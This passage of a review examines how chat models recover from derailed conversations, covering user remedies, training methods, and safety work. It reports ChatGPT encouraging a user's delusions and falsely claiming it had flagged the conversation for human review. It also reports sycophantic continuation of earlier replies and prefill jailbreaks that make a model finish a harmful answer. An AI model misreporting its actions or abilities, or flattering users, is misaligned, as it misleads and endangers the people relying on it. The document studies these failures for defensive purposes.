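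With a minimum of 10, for example, a projection of 7 goes up to 10 and one of 12 stays the same. The researchers set the minimum at about the average projection for the model's usual character and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful replies to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of math, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. In a replay of the conversation about consciousness with the same user messages, the capped model gave measured answers and didn't encourage the delusion. In a replay of a conversation with a user in severe distress, the capped Llama recognized the danger that the uncapped model had missed.

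The cap was in place from the first turn, so these replays test whether it prevents drift, not whether it helps a model recover. The experiments also used simulated users and open models without reasoning, none of them among the strongest of their time. Larger models with more safety training may drift less or recover more easily.

### Continuing an older model's conversation

In an account of user wellbeing published in late 2025, Anthropic describes a more direct test of recovery. It used real conversations about suicide and self-harm, shared by users through a feedback button, in which older Claude models had sometimes replied inappropriately. Anthropic gave a newer model each conversation up to some point, with the old replies labeled as the new model's own, and scored whether it continued appropriately. Researchers use the same technique to plant wrong answers, but here the replies were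 ones a model had actually given to a user.

Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It also tested how the models handled single messages and whole conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table gives the share of appropriate responses, with a dash where Anthropic gives no figure.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
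|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Whole conversation | 86% | 78% | – | 56% |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 91% | 73% | – | 36% |
| Continuing a conversation, scored for sycophancy | 10% | 16.5% | 37% | – |

Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to nearly every dangerous message sent on its own, but in only about a third of the troubled conversations. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of those conversations. Both models generate text one token at a time, so the difference between them is hard to reconcile with the idea that any language model must continue a bad conversation. Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt it uses in the Claude app, so the improvement must come from the model itself.

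The 91% isn't proof of full recovery. This test used different cases from the test of whole conversations, so Opus 4.5's higher score doesn't mean that a bad beginning does no harm. A direct comparison would give the model the same conversation with the inappropriate replies replaced by good ones. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the model kept responding appropriately when the user kept writing.

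The sycophancy scores are much worse, even though the same models did well elsewhere. In simulated conversations that started from scratch, all three newer models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. But when Opus 4.5 was given an old conversation to continue, it changed course appropriately only 10% of the time. A model can therefore be unlikely to start flattering users but likely to continue once its context shows it doing so. Nam and colleagues' finding that planted replies can reverse a model's usual stance is consistent with this.

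Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to challenge users more, which some people found excessive, and reduced this in Opus 4.5. The scores are also harder to interpret than those for self-harm. Anthropic used a broad set of old conversations without selecting those with inappropriate replies, so some may have contained little to correct. Even so, it accepts that all three models have considerable room for improvement.

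The two subjects may differ because of what the user's latest message contains. A message about self-harm can signal danger clearly enough to trigger a response that the developer has specifically trained. Someone who is happily developing a false theory gives no such signal, and to recover the conversation the model would have to contradict both the user and its own earlier replies. If this explanation is right, conversations in which delusions build up in a friendly tone will be among the hardest to recover.

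### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

One such conversation ran for nearly a month in May 2025. ChatGPT persuaded a user named Allan Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him, and it urged him to contact government agencies. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analyzed the transcripts, which total more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

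The episode ended when Brooks realized that ChatGPT had been encouraging false beliefs. He wrote that the conversation needed to go to OpenAI immediately, and ChatGPT said it would escalate the matter for internal review. When Brooks asked whether it was telling the truth, ChatGPT assured him that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation alert and that it had manually raised another. A few hours later, he asked about the report, and ChatGPT told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

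ChatGPT had invented all of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. After Brooks objected, the subject of the replies changed and ChatGPT agreed that something had gone badly wrong. But it still told him what he wanted to hear, even after he asked directly whether its claims were true. As with the apologies in Lee's test, the model's agreement was weak evidence that its behavior had changed.

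The long history may not have caused the false assurances. Adler describes another distressed user who believed that he was reaching OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT, so the model may have given wrong information about its own abilities in any conversation. Asking a fresh chat whether it could report a problem to OpenAI would have helped show whether the history was the cause. If the fresh chat gave the same answer, a restart would have removed the delusional material but not the false assurances. Adler recommends giving the model an accurate list of what the product can do and testing whether it describes its abilities honestly.

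Brooks next wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts. A separate program doesn't have to continue the conversation, so it can detect trouble that the model keeps missing. Anthropic uses such a program in its app to look for signs of suicidal thoughts. When the program finds them, a banner directs the user to people who can help, whatever Claude writes next.

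## Correcting, editing, summarising and restarting compared

A user can correct the model, send a reminder, regenerate the latest reply, edit an earlier message, carry a summary into a new chat, or open an empty one. These remedies differ mainly in how much of the old text the model still reads.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes a real coding conversation in which the model did better without its previous reply. On the second turn, the user asked for code using UMAP, a method that draws complex data as a map with similar items close together. On the fifth turn, the user wrote "use t-SNE instead", another such method. With its previous reply in the context, the model copied the Jaccard distance setting from the UMAP program into the t-SNE program, which introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct t-SNE code.

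Suppose the user had also discovered on the third turn that the computer can handle only 10,000 rows. A good remedy would remove the Jaccard distance and keep the row limit.

### What each remedy leaves in the context

| Remedy | What it removes | Is the UMAP program still there? | Is the row limit still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Reminder | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
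| Regenerating the reply | The latest reply | Yes | Yes |
| Editing the fifth message | Its old wording and the latest reply | Yes | Yes |
| Editing the second message | Its old wording and everything after it | No | Only if the user adds it |
| New conversation with a summary | The original text | No, but the summary may mention Jaccard | Only if the summary includes it |
| Empty restart | Everything | No | Only if the user repeats it |

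A correction such as "don't use Jaccard distance" identifies the fault, but two programs that contain it remain in the conversation. Reminding the model that the user wants a t-SNE map of at most 10,000 rows would help if it had forgotten the limit, but wouldn't address the distance setting.

Regenerating gives the model another try with the same context, so it works only if the error appears in some replies and not others. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the effect of having a failed draft in the prompt varied widely. Nemotron-32B solved 89% of their AIME 2025 problems at least once in five attempts with the draft, compared with 92% without it. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B solved 68% with the draft and 99% without it. Making several attempts helps only if the user can tell which one is right.

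Editing an earlier message creates a branch, and the model no longer reads what followed that message in the old version. In the closest experiment to this, Li and colleagues replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and let the model rewrite everything after it. In conversations that had gone wrong, this raised the score by an average of 14.8 points. Some of that gain probably came just from rerunning failed conversations.

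At least one replacement improved the score in 151 of the 237 conversations, and 100 of those had more than one reply whose replacement helped, so a user may have several good places to branch from. But a reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to the effect of replacing it, so a rule such as "go back two messages" would be unreliable. The researchers reused the user's later messages word for word. A person who goes back can write better ones, so editing may work better than this experiment suggests.

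A summary removes the old code but can turn a choice the model made into a requirement. If the summary lists "t-SNE map, Jaccard distance, at most 10,000 rows", nothing in the new conversation shows that the model, not the user, chose Jaccard distance.

Even a new conversation may not start empty, because Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot can retain information from past conversations, according to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026). The paper also found that deleting a single message from a Gemini chat doesn't fully remove its content, because later replies that depended on the message still contain the information. This supports Roo Code's advice to delete a nonsensical tool result before the model has processed it.

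### Deleting the model's own replies

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tested shortened conversation histories on real chats from the WildChat and ShareLM collections. GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models answered the users' messages with either the full history or one of several shortened versions, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

Replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full text. With the full text, models sometimes repeated their old replies instead of addressing the new message. The summaries also made the typical new reply about 25% shorter. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping everything. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, while deleting the whole history lowered it substantially.

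The study didn't select conversations that had gone wrong, so although these results show that old replies are often unnecessary, they don't show that removing them repairs a derailed conversation. The old replies also came from the chat logs, so most were written by a different model from the one being tested. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, leaving them out often made little difference.

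The study also used the math problems that Laban and colleagues had split over several turns, and removing the model's replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In one failed conversation, a detail the model had invented led to a wrong answer several turns later. In another, a flawed argument led the model to conclude that the problem was impossible.

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, deleting replies from every conversation fixed some that had failed but made some successful ones fail. At the rates they found, deletion helps overall only when more than about 22% of conversations would otherwise fail, which is a reason for software not to delete replies automatically from every chat. A user who knows that a conversation has failed has less to lose by deleting replies, though the old replies may still contain useful work.

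Software could instead decide case by case whether to keep a model's old replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* trained a small classifier to predict whether GPT-5.2 would need its old replies for the next answer. This kept more than 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the tokens, so it saved money but did not improve the answers. The classifier also worked for other models, which suggests that the need for old replies depends mostly on the conversation. The model can matter too, since DeepSeek V3.2 was the only one in Li and colleagues' tests that did worse overall without its old replies.

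### Repairing a failed draft

A user can try to clean up a failed attempt instead of deleting it. Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In REVISE, the model reads the problem and the failed draft, writes an improved draft, and then solves the problem with the improved draft in its context. In FILTER, the model first plans a solution without seeing the draft, then picks out the steps of the draft that are correct and fit the plan, and finally solves the problem with only those steps in its context.

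The table shows accuracy averaged across six open models. The scores for the untouched draft come from a prompt with no instruction to check the draft, because the final step of REVISE and FILTER has no such instruction either.

| Task | No draft | Failed draft | REVISE | FILTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 65% | 50% | 61% | 67% |
| AIME 2025 (math) | 61% | 45% | 55% | 62% |
| HMMT 2024 (math) | 43% | 35% | 48% | 41% |
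| HMMT 2025 (math) | 59% | 49% | 59% | 58% |
| GPQA (science) | 55% | 29% | 36% | 54% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 64% | 25% | 32% | 55% |
| CRUXEval (code reasoning) | 69% | 52% | 62% | 61% |
| Game of 24 (puzzle) | 78% | 43% | 63% | 78% |
| Average | 62% | 41% | 52% | 60% |

On average, FILTER regained about 90% of the accuracy lost to the failed draft and REVISE about half. REVISE did especially badly on GPQA and MMLU-Redux, probably because the draft is already influencing the model when the model revises it. FILTER avoids some of this influence because the plan comes from a clean context, but it still relies on the model to judge which steps are sound, and that judgment can fail. On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-32B scored 39% with FILTER and 71% with no draft.

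Solving the problem with no draft, which is equivalent to an empty restart, did slightly better on average than either method. Cheng and colleagues estimate that cleaning up a draft also at least doubles the cost, and for the same money a user could get two or three fresh answers and compare them. Deleting the failed draft is therefore usually better for a self-contained problem. Filtering makes more sense when the old attempt contains something a fresh one would lack, such as the row limit in the coding example, though this is an inference because contest problems contain no such discoveries.

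### Deciding when to reset

Some researchers have tried to automate the decision to restart. *ERGO* (2025) uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the model gives each possible token $y$ a probability $p(y)$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y).$$

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33, while an even choice has 0.69. When the average entropy rises by more than a set threshold, the system asks the model to rewrite all the user's messages so far as one clear prompt, then continues from that prompt without the old replies. According to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, this can outperform keeping the full history in math and coding tasks spread over several turns, but it has been tested only in simulated conversations.

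A rise in uncertainty is a plausible warning sign, but a model can be confidently wrong. The small model that kept repeating one answer after Nam and colleagues planted mistakes would probably have had low entropy, so this trigger could miss the conversations that most need a restart.

*The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) found that a model's attempts to debug its own code become less effective roughly exponentially, at a rate that differs between models. Its method calculates how many attempts each model should make before restarting, then clears the history and keeps only the original problem statement. The total is six attempts with or without restarts, which keeps the comparison fair.

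A made-up example shows why the timing matters. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds 30% of the time, a first correction succeeds 40% of the time, and each further correction is half as likely to succeed as the one before. A user with six attempts could divide them in these ways:

| Use of six attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One conversation with five corrections | 72% |
| Two conversations with two corrections each | 89% |
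| Three conversations with one correction each | 93% |
| Six conversations with no corrections | 88% |

In this example, correcting once and then restarting works best, because a first correction is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt, while a second is less likely to. But this assumes that every problem is equally hard and that a restart fully restores the original odds of success. If later corrections fail mainly because only hard problems remain, restarting will help much less.

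### Consolidating before a restart

Laban and colleagues recommend that users try again in a new conversation, because continuing with a model that is lost tends to be ineffective and a model's replies vary by chance. They also recommend putting all the requirements into a single message before trying again, because models use information poorly when it is spread over several turns.

When a user has explained a task in pieces, putting all the details in one message probably helps more than the restart itself. If the user gave the details one at a time again in a new conversation, the same problem could recur.

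To save users effort, the researchers suggest asking the model, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far," and copying its answer into a new conversation. They did not test this step. The combined instructions in their experiment came from pieces that people had checked, whereas a confused model might leave out a requirement or add one of its own. When Liu and colleagues had a second model rewrite each conversation as a complete request, scores rose but stayed well below those with the original instruction. Users should therefore check the model's summary before relying on it.

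The request is worded sensibly because it covers only what the user said, not what the model concluded. In the coding example, the list should include the row limit, which the user reported, but not the Jaccard distance, which the model chose. The list would also leave out anything the model had found, such as the cause of an error message. The user could ask for those findings separately and keep only the ones that a test or document confirms.

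Laban and colleagues describe both recommendations as cumbersome workarounds, and say that better models should make them unnecessary.

### What a restart costs

A restart also removes any correct work. Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts in the context generally produced large gains, although models could still struggle when wrong drafts outnumbered right ones. Losing useful drafts may explain why programming scores fell when Li and colleagues deleted the old replies.

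Constraints discovered during a conversation are easy to lose because the original request often omits them. A user who copies only the first message of the coding conversation into a new chat may get a correct t-SNE program that runs out of memory. The model would then need to be given the row limit again, and the user might mistake the memory problem for another failure of the same kind.

A summary can preserve such discoveries, but the poor results of REVISE suggest that the model may write it badly, because in both cases it has to produce a better text while reading the faulty one. Judging by FILTER, it would be safer to describe the task in a new conversation, ask for a plan, and only then paste in the parts of the old work that fit. No experiment described here has tested this on whole conversations. The user could also write the summary, which takes more effort but avoids relying on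 the model's judgment.

One-sentence summaries gave good results, but they replaced only the model's replies and left the user's messages intact, so every requirement was still there in the user's own words. Compressing an entire history is riskier. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, agents with compressed histories did worse as tasks got longer.

### How often corrections work in real chats

The best measure of correction would be the share of real users' corrections that work and keep working. The available data come close to this but don't provide it.

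In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, GPT-5.2 wrote 729 replies in 150 WildChat conversations, and a second model checked them for material wrongly carried over from earlier replies. The second model flagged 104 replies (14.3%), in 59 of the conversations (39.3%). In the most common problem (39 cases), GPT-5.2 stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply despite a correction or new instruction from the user. In a similar case with a smaller model, the user asked for a reflection on some code and got another version of the code.

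The study counted these failures but not the corrections that worked, so it can't give a success rate. The 39 cases include new requests as well as corrections. The figures also depend on a model's judgment, although the researchers checked some of the flagged replies by hand.

To test whether length was the cause, the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. This makes length an unlikely cause, but the result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't carry over an error from a reply that isn't in its context.

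*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* reports the figures closest to a success rate, 89% for a large model and 53% for a small one. But those models were revising old replies after reading the user's complaint, and the figures don't show whether the problem came back later.

Chat logs are also hard to interpret because users give up. Some people in the WildChat data abandoned a conversation and opened a new one, so nobody can know whether another correction would have worked. If users tend to leave the worst conversations early, corrections in the logs will look more successful than they would if everyone had continued.

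### Choosing a remedy

The evidence supports different choices for different failures:

| What went wrong | What to try first | If that fails | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact that the user can correct | State the right answer | Edit a message from before the error | Experiments support the correction; the edit is an inference |
| Wrong reasoning on a self-contained problem | Open a new conversation with only the problem | Compare several fresh answers or check them with a tool | Experiments on math, science and puzzles |
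| Requirements spread over many messages | Consolidate them and start again | Check the list for missing or invented requirements | Experiments with lists that people had checked |
| A forgotten instruction | Send a reminder | Repeat it in each message | Small experiments |
| Old material leaking into new work | Edit a message from before the leak | Start again and paste in only the parts that work | Mostly inference |
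| A change of character or a shared delusion | Open a new conversation without a summary | Ask a person outside the conversation | Inference from a few cases |

For errors in long projects, one or two corrections are usually worth trying before a restart. The second should add information, such as an error message or the faulty step, because explanations helped far more in Jiang and colleagues' tests than just saying whether an answer was right. Anthropic's limit of two failed corrections is a reasonable rule of thumb, but no study described here has tested it by randomly assigning conversations that reached that limit to a third correction or a restart.

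How many corrections to try before restarting also depends on what the history contains. A user who has written only a few messages loses little by restarting after one failed correction. Someone with hours of tested work should first try going back to the last good point, which keeps that work and removes the failed attempts.

If a new conversation with all the necessary information fails in the same way, the earlier conversation is probably not the cause. More restarts are unlikely to help, and the user would do better to break the problem into smaller parts, find missing information, or try another model.

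## Training models to recover

Correcting, editing and restarting all change the text a model reads. A developer can instead train the model to handle a context that contains errors, which would leave users with less to repair. Ordinary training does little to prepare a model for this. The model learns first from text people wrote and then from examples of good replies, and neither contains many cases where the model makes a mistake and then recovers.

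Reinforcement learning comes closer to teaching recovery, because the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. A reasoning model can make an error partway through its reasoning, retract it and still earn the reward. But each problem normally starts in a clean context, with all the information in one message. The model therefore practices retracting errors it has just made, but not errors it gave a user in an earlier turn.

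This kind of training can make recovery worse. Nam and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5 3B on the school science test ARC, without any errors in the context. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the model scored 72% before the training and 14% afterward. Two other small models improved by 1 and 11 points on the same test, so the training doesn't always cause a drop. *ICPO* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning also makes models overconfident, so they give definite answers to vague requests and are more likely to get lost later in the conversation.

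### Practice on the learner's own mistakes

DAgger was an early answer to the same problem. An expert shows the learner what to do in the situations the learner reached by itself. After several rounds, the training examples cover the learner's typical mistakes and how to recover from each.

Ross and colleagues tried this in a kart-racing game. Training on more of the expert's laps didn't stop the learner from falling off the track, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

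To train a chat model in this way, researchers need contexts in which something has gone wrong and good replies to them. They can plant the errors or let the model make them. Good replies are fairly easy to get, because the same model usually does better in a clean context, and researchers can use its answers from there in place of the expert's. Training the model to copy those answers can bring it up to its performance in a clean context, but probably not far beyond it.

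### Planted errors

Nam and colleagues also ran the reinforcement learning with wrong answers planted in the conversations, rewarding the model when it answered correctly anyway. They trained three small models on ARC and, separately, on ToMBench, a test of reasoning about what other people think and know. They tested the models trained on ARC on two other exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and those trained on ToMBench on two other tests of social reasoning.

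They report relative accuracy gains of 43% after planted replies and 60% after user mistakes, compared with the same training without errors. In their detailed results, average accuracy rose from about 41% to 56% after planted replies, which is closer to a 38% gain, and from 33% to 52% after user mistakes. The table gives averages over three tests. The context contained three planted replies in every column of figures except the first.

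| Model and type of test | Untrained, no mistakes | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, science and general exams | 55% | 40% | 39% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 2B, science and general exams | 43% | 22% | 29% | 46% |
| Qwen3 4B, science and general exams | 68% | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, social reasoning | 61% | 43% | 46% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B, social reasoning | 40% | 15% | 25% | 63% |
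| Qwen3 4B, social reasoning | 62% | 46% | 47% | 65% |

The two Qwen models recovered little or nothing on the exams. On social reasoning, all three models finished with higher scores than they originally had when there were no mistakes, so they probably also got better at that type of question.

Some of the improvement may come from models learning a shortcut, which is to avoid whatever answer was given earlier. After the training, Gemma 2 2B scored 34% on GPQA with three planted mistakes but only 14% on a first attempt in a clean context. The planted answer was always wrong, so a model that avoided it and guessed among the other three options would score 33%. In a real conversation the earlier answer is often right, and a model using this shortcut would abandon it. Testing the trained models on transcripts with correct earlier answers would show whether they do this.

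Training with planted errors helped much less with mistakes that the models made themselves. When Qwen3 4B could make three attempts at each GPQA question, with its earlier attempts in the context, it solved 54% after this training, 53% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 54% before either. Qwen2.5 3B scored one point higher than it did after ordinary training. Gemma 2 2B scored eight points higher, perhaps because avoiding earlier answers helps on multiple-choice questions.

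Recovering from a planted error is a different task from correcting one the model made itself. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 problems from a clean start and never solves the other 40. Planting an error in all 100 conversations might lower its score to 45. Training that canceled the effect of those errors would raise the score back to 60. But the model's own mistakes are all on the 40 problems it could never solve, so there is no lost ability to restore. Nam and colleagues add that a model's own errors are answers it already tends to give, so they probably attract it more strongly than random errors do.

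### Discarding a failed draft

Cheng and colleagues trained a model to recover without the user having to restart the conversation. They chose GPT-OSS-20B, which had lost more accuracy than most models when its prompt contained a failed draft. The training set had 40,000 math problems with a wrong draft and 40,000 with a correct one. Small open models wrote all the drafts.

The researchers put together examples of reasoning for GPT-OSS-20B to imitate. If a draft was wrong, the example began with a check, written by the model, that correctly rejected it. The example then had a sentence about needing to think again and a successful solution that the model had written without seeing the draft. If a draft was correct, the draft's answer followed the check. The researchers wanted to teach the model to start afresh only when it had found an error.

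| Problem set | No draft, before training | Failed draft, before | Failed draft, after | Correct draft, before | Correct draft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 40.6% | 73.1% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 73.6% | 49.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 19.2% | 70.3% | 44.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% | 27.8% | 76.8% | 49.1% |

The training recovered two-thirds of the loss on AIME 2024 but much less on the other sets. Averaged over all four, it recovered 9 of the 33 points lost to a failed draft. When the trained model correctly rejected the draft on AIME 2024, it scored 52.9%, about the same as the original model with no draft. The remaining loss on that set therefore probably came from attempts in which it accepted a wrong draft, whose answer it had learned to reuse. This doesn't explain the loss on AIME 2025, where the model scored only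 38.7% even after rejecting the draft, compared with 43.3% before the training.

The trained model also made worse use of correct drafts, losing 25 points on average, even though half of its examples had taught it to reuse them. If a share $q$ of the drafts is wrong, the training pays off only when

$$9.4\,q > 25.0\,(1-q),$$

which requires $q$ to be above 73%. On AIME 2024 alone, the threshold is about 49%. Software that knew a conversation had failed could switch to such a model, but using it for every conversation would do more harm than good if most drafts were right.

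Changing the prompt worked better than the training. The test prompt told the model to check the draft step by step, which had already been shown to hurt GPT-OSS-20B. Without that instruction, the untrained model averaged 40% on the four sets with a failed draft, compared with 27% for the trained model with it. The method may still be useful, since the trained model might also do better with the shorter prompt, and removing the instruction had helped Qwen3-32B very little. But the result means that much of what the training fixed was one model's poor response to one instruction.

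Cheng and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the same problems, rewarding only a correct final answer. This raised scores by about 4 points on average when the model was given a failed draft, less than half the gain from training on the assembled examples. They suggest that rewarding the final answer doesn't explicitly teach a model to restart its reasoning.

### Several attempts and whole conversations

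A model rewarded for a correct second attempt can earn that reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, without learning to correct itself. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called SCoRe. SCoRe first trains the model to improve its second attempt while keeping its first attempt close to what it would have written without the training. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus when the second is better. Before the training, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition math problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. Afterward, revising raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%.

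*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used simpler feedback. During training, the model made several attempts at a problem and received only a message such as "Try again" after each failure. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that accuracy over several turns rose by up to 14%, with no loss on single questions. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, models without such training often returned to the same wrong options after a correction.

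These methods give the model the whole problem at the start. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy*, instead trained models on conversations like those of Laban and colleagues, in which the user reveals a task piece by piece. The model's replies stayed in the context, and only its last reply could earn a reward. In 10% of the conversations, they withheld some pieces and rewarded the model for saying that it couldn't answer yet.

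A model learns slowly from long conversations if it nearly always fails. The training algorithm generates four conversations for the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the model learns nothing when all four fail or all succeed. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, only 19% of groups contain both outcomes, compared with 88% if it succeeds half the time. Li and colleagues therefore trained the model first on whole problems, then on problems split into more and more pieces, up to five. They added a piece only when the average reward reached 80% of its level on whole problems.

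The researchers measured success by dividing the model's score in conversation by its score when all the pieces came in one message. Training raised Qwen3-8B's average ratio over four tasks from 62.6% to 75.1%. Database queries improved most, although the training contained only math and programming. Training the model to imitate the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro instead left the ratio almost unchanged, at 62.7%. Good examples from another model did not teach Qwen3-8B to handle its own mistakes, just as the expert's laps did not teach the learner in the kart game.

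The researchers varied the share of conversations with missing pieces for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B:

| Share with missing pieces | Score in conversation relative to one message | Abstains when pieces are missing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Without a reward for abstaining, the ratio rose by 5.5 points and the model became more willing to guess. Adding the reward in 10% of conversations raised the ratio by another 7.6 points, so more than half of the gain seems to come from preventing early wrong answers rather than recovering after them. When half of the conversations had missing pieces, the model learned to abstain almost regardless of what it had been told.

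Abstaining doesn't help when the user gives a wrong detail and corrects it later, because the model had every reason to answer the first time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, included this case in their tests. For each model, they collected conversations and kept those in which it did worse than when it received the same information in one message. They then trained only the last reply, with a reward for a correct answer and a smaller bonus for resembling what the model would have written in a fresh conversation. For a reply with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the bonus is proportional to

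$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid \text{full request},\, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)^{1/T},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the original model gives each token when it reads the full request instead of the conversation. In the problem about Andrew's pastries, a reply that still relied on the pastries the model had invented would get a low $R_s$, because nothing in the full request makes them likely.

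The table gives average accuracy over four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. All the training used math problems.

| Training | Details added over several turns, math | Details added over several turns, code | User corrects wrong details, math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 26% | 67% |
| Imitating the model's correct fresh answers | 67% | 28% | 64% |
| Preferring correct fresh answers to failed ones | 63% | 28% | 56% |
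| Reinforcement learning, correct answers only | 72% | 30% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning with the bonus | 78% | 34% | 78% |

After a user's correction, models trained by imitation or on preferences did worse, while those trained by reinforcement learning did about 10 points better. Practice on conversations that had gone wrong mattered much more here than the bonus, which pulls the model toward its own fresh answers and added only about one point. The bonus helped more when details arrived gradually. Without any check on the final answer, the bonus alone worked about as well as the full method, which could be useful for tasks that no program can grade. But it can't help when the model's fresh answers are wrong.

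The training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on math conversations to the level it reached when it received everything in one message, which is full recovery by this measure. In a more realistic test with Llama 3.1 8B, another model played the user and chose what to reveal next. Llama's score on math conversations rose from 44% to 65%, still below its single-message score of 75%. CollabLLM, an earlier method that trains models to ask for more details, brought no improvement in the same test.

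The training also seems to have avoided the trade-off that Cheng and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how closely each final reply followed the previous one. The untrained models followed their previous reply just as closely whether the conversation was heading for a right answer or a wrong one. After training, they departed from it mainly in conversations that had been heading for a wrong answer. The trained models' summaries of long documents supplied over several turns also improved or stayed about the same, so the models had not simply learned to ignore the history.

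These are encouraging results for small models on tasks with clear answers. *ICPO* also reports a 75% average relative improvement in conversations from its own form of reinforcement learning, equivalent to a rise from 40% to 70%. But the tests by Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues end with the reply that should contain the answer, so they can't show lasting recovery, which would require the model to keep answering later questions correctly.

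### Turning back after a harmful opening

Safety researchers have studied recovery within a single reply. Chat models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer as though it came from the model, the model will often continue it, because its training included few examples of replies that recover from a harmful start.

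To remedy this, they took harmful requests, added up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and trained the model to continue with a refusal. Before this training, Llama 2 7B Chat completed the harmful answer in 42% of cases after a five-token opening and 57% after a forty-token one. Afterward, these rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training protected less well against other attacks. One method, which searches for strings of characters that make a model comply, still succeeded in 19% of cases on one set of requests, down from 66%.

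A model ordinarily can't withdraw text it has generated, so if it begins a harmful reply and then refuses, the user can still read the harmful opening. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a special marker when a reply had become unsafe and then to begin again. The software discards everything before the marker, so the user sees only the new reply. The share of unsafe replies from Llama 3 8B fell from 6.1% to 1.5% without a loss of helpfulness, though each discarded passage adds some delay. The method works only if the model detects that its text is unsafe.

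Reasoning models can also go wrong while reasoning, before they write any answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Smith and colleagues (2025) started a model's reasoning with a flawed passage and used reinforcement learning to reward a good final answer. The passage gave reasons to help with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones, so a model could succeed in this training by always rejecting the passage, but not by always refusing the request. They report better resistance to attacks and fewer needless refusals, with no loss of reasoning ability.

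The harmful text in these experiments is part of the current reply, but in a conversation that has gone wrong, the model has already finished several bad replies, and the user may have welcomed them. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that recovery in one kind of conversation doesn't guarantee recovery in another. The model usually responded appropriately when it continued troubled conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did so in only 10% of the conversations scored for sycophancy.
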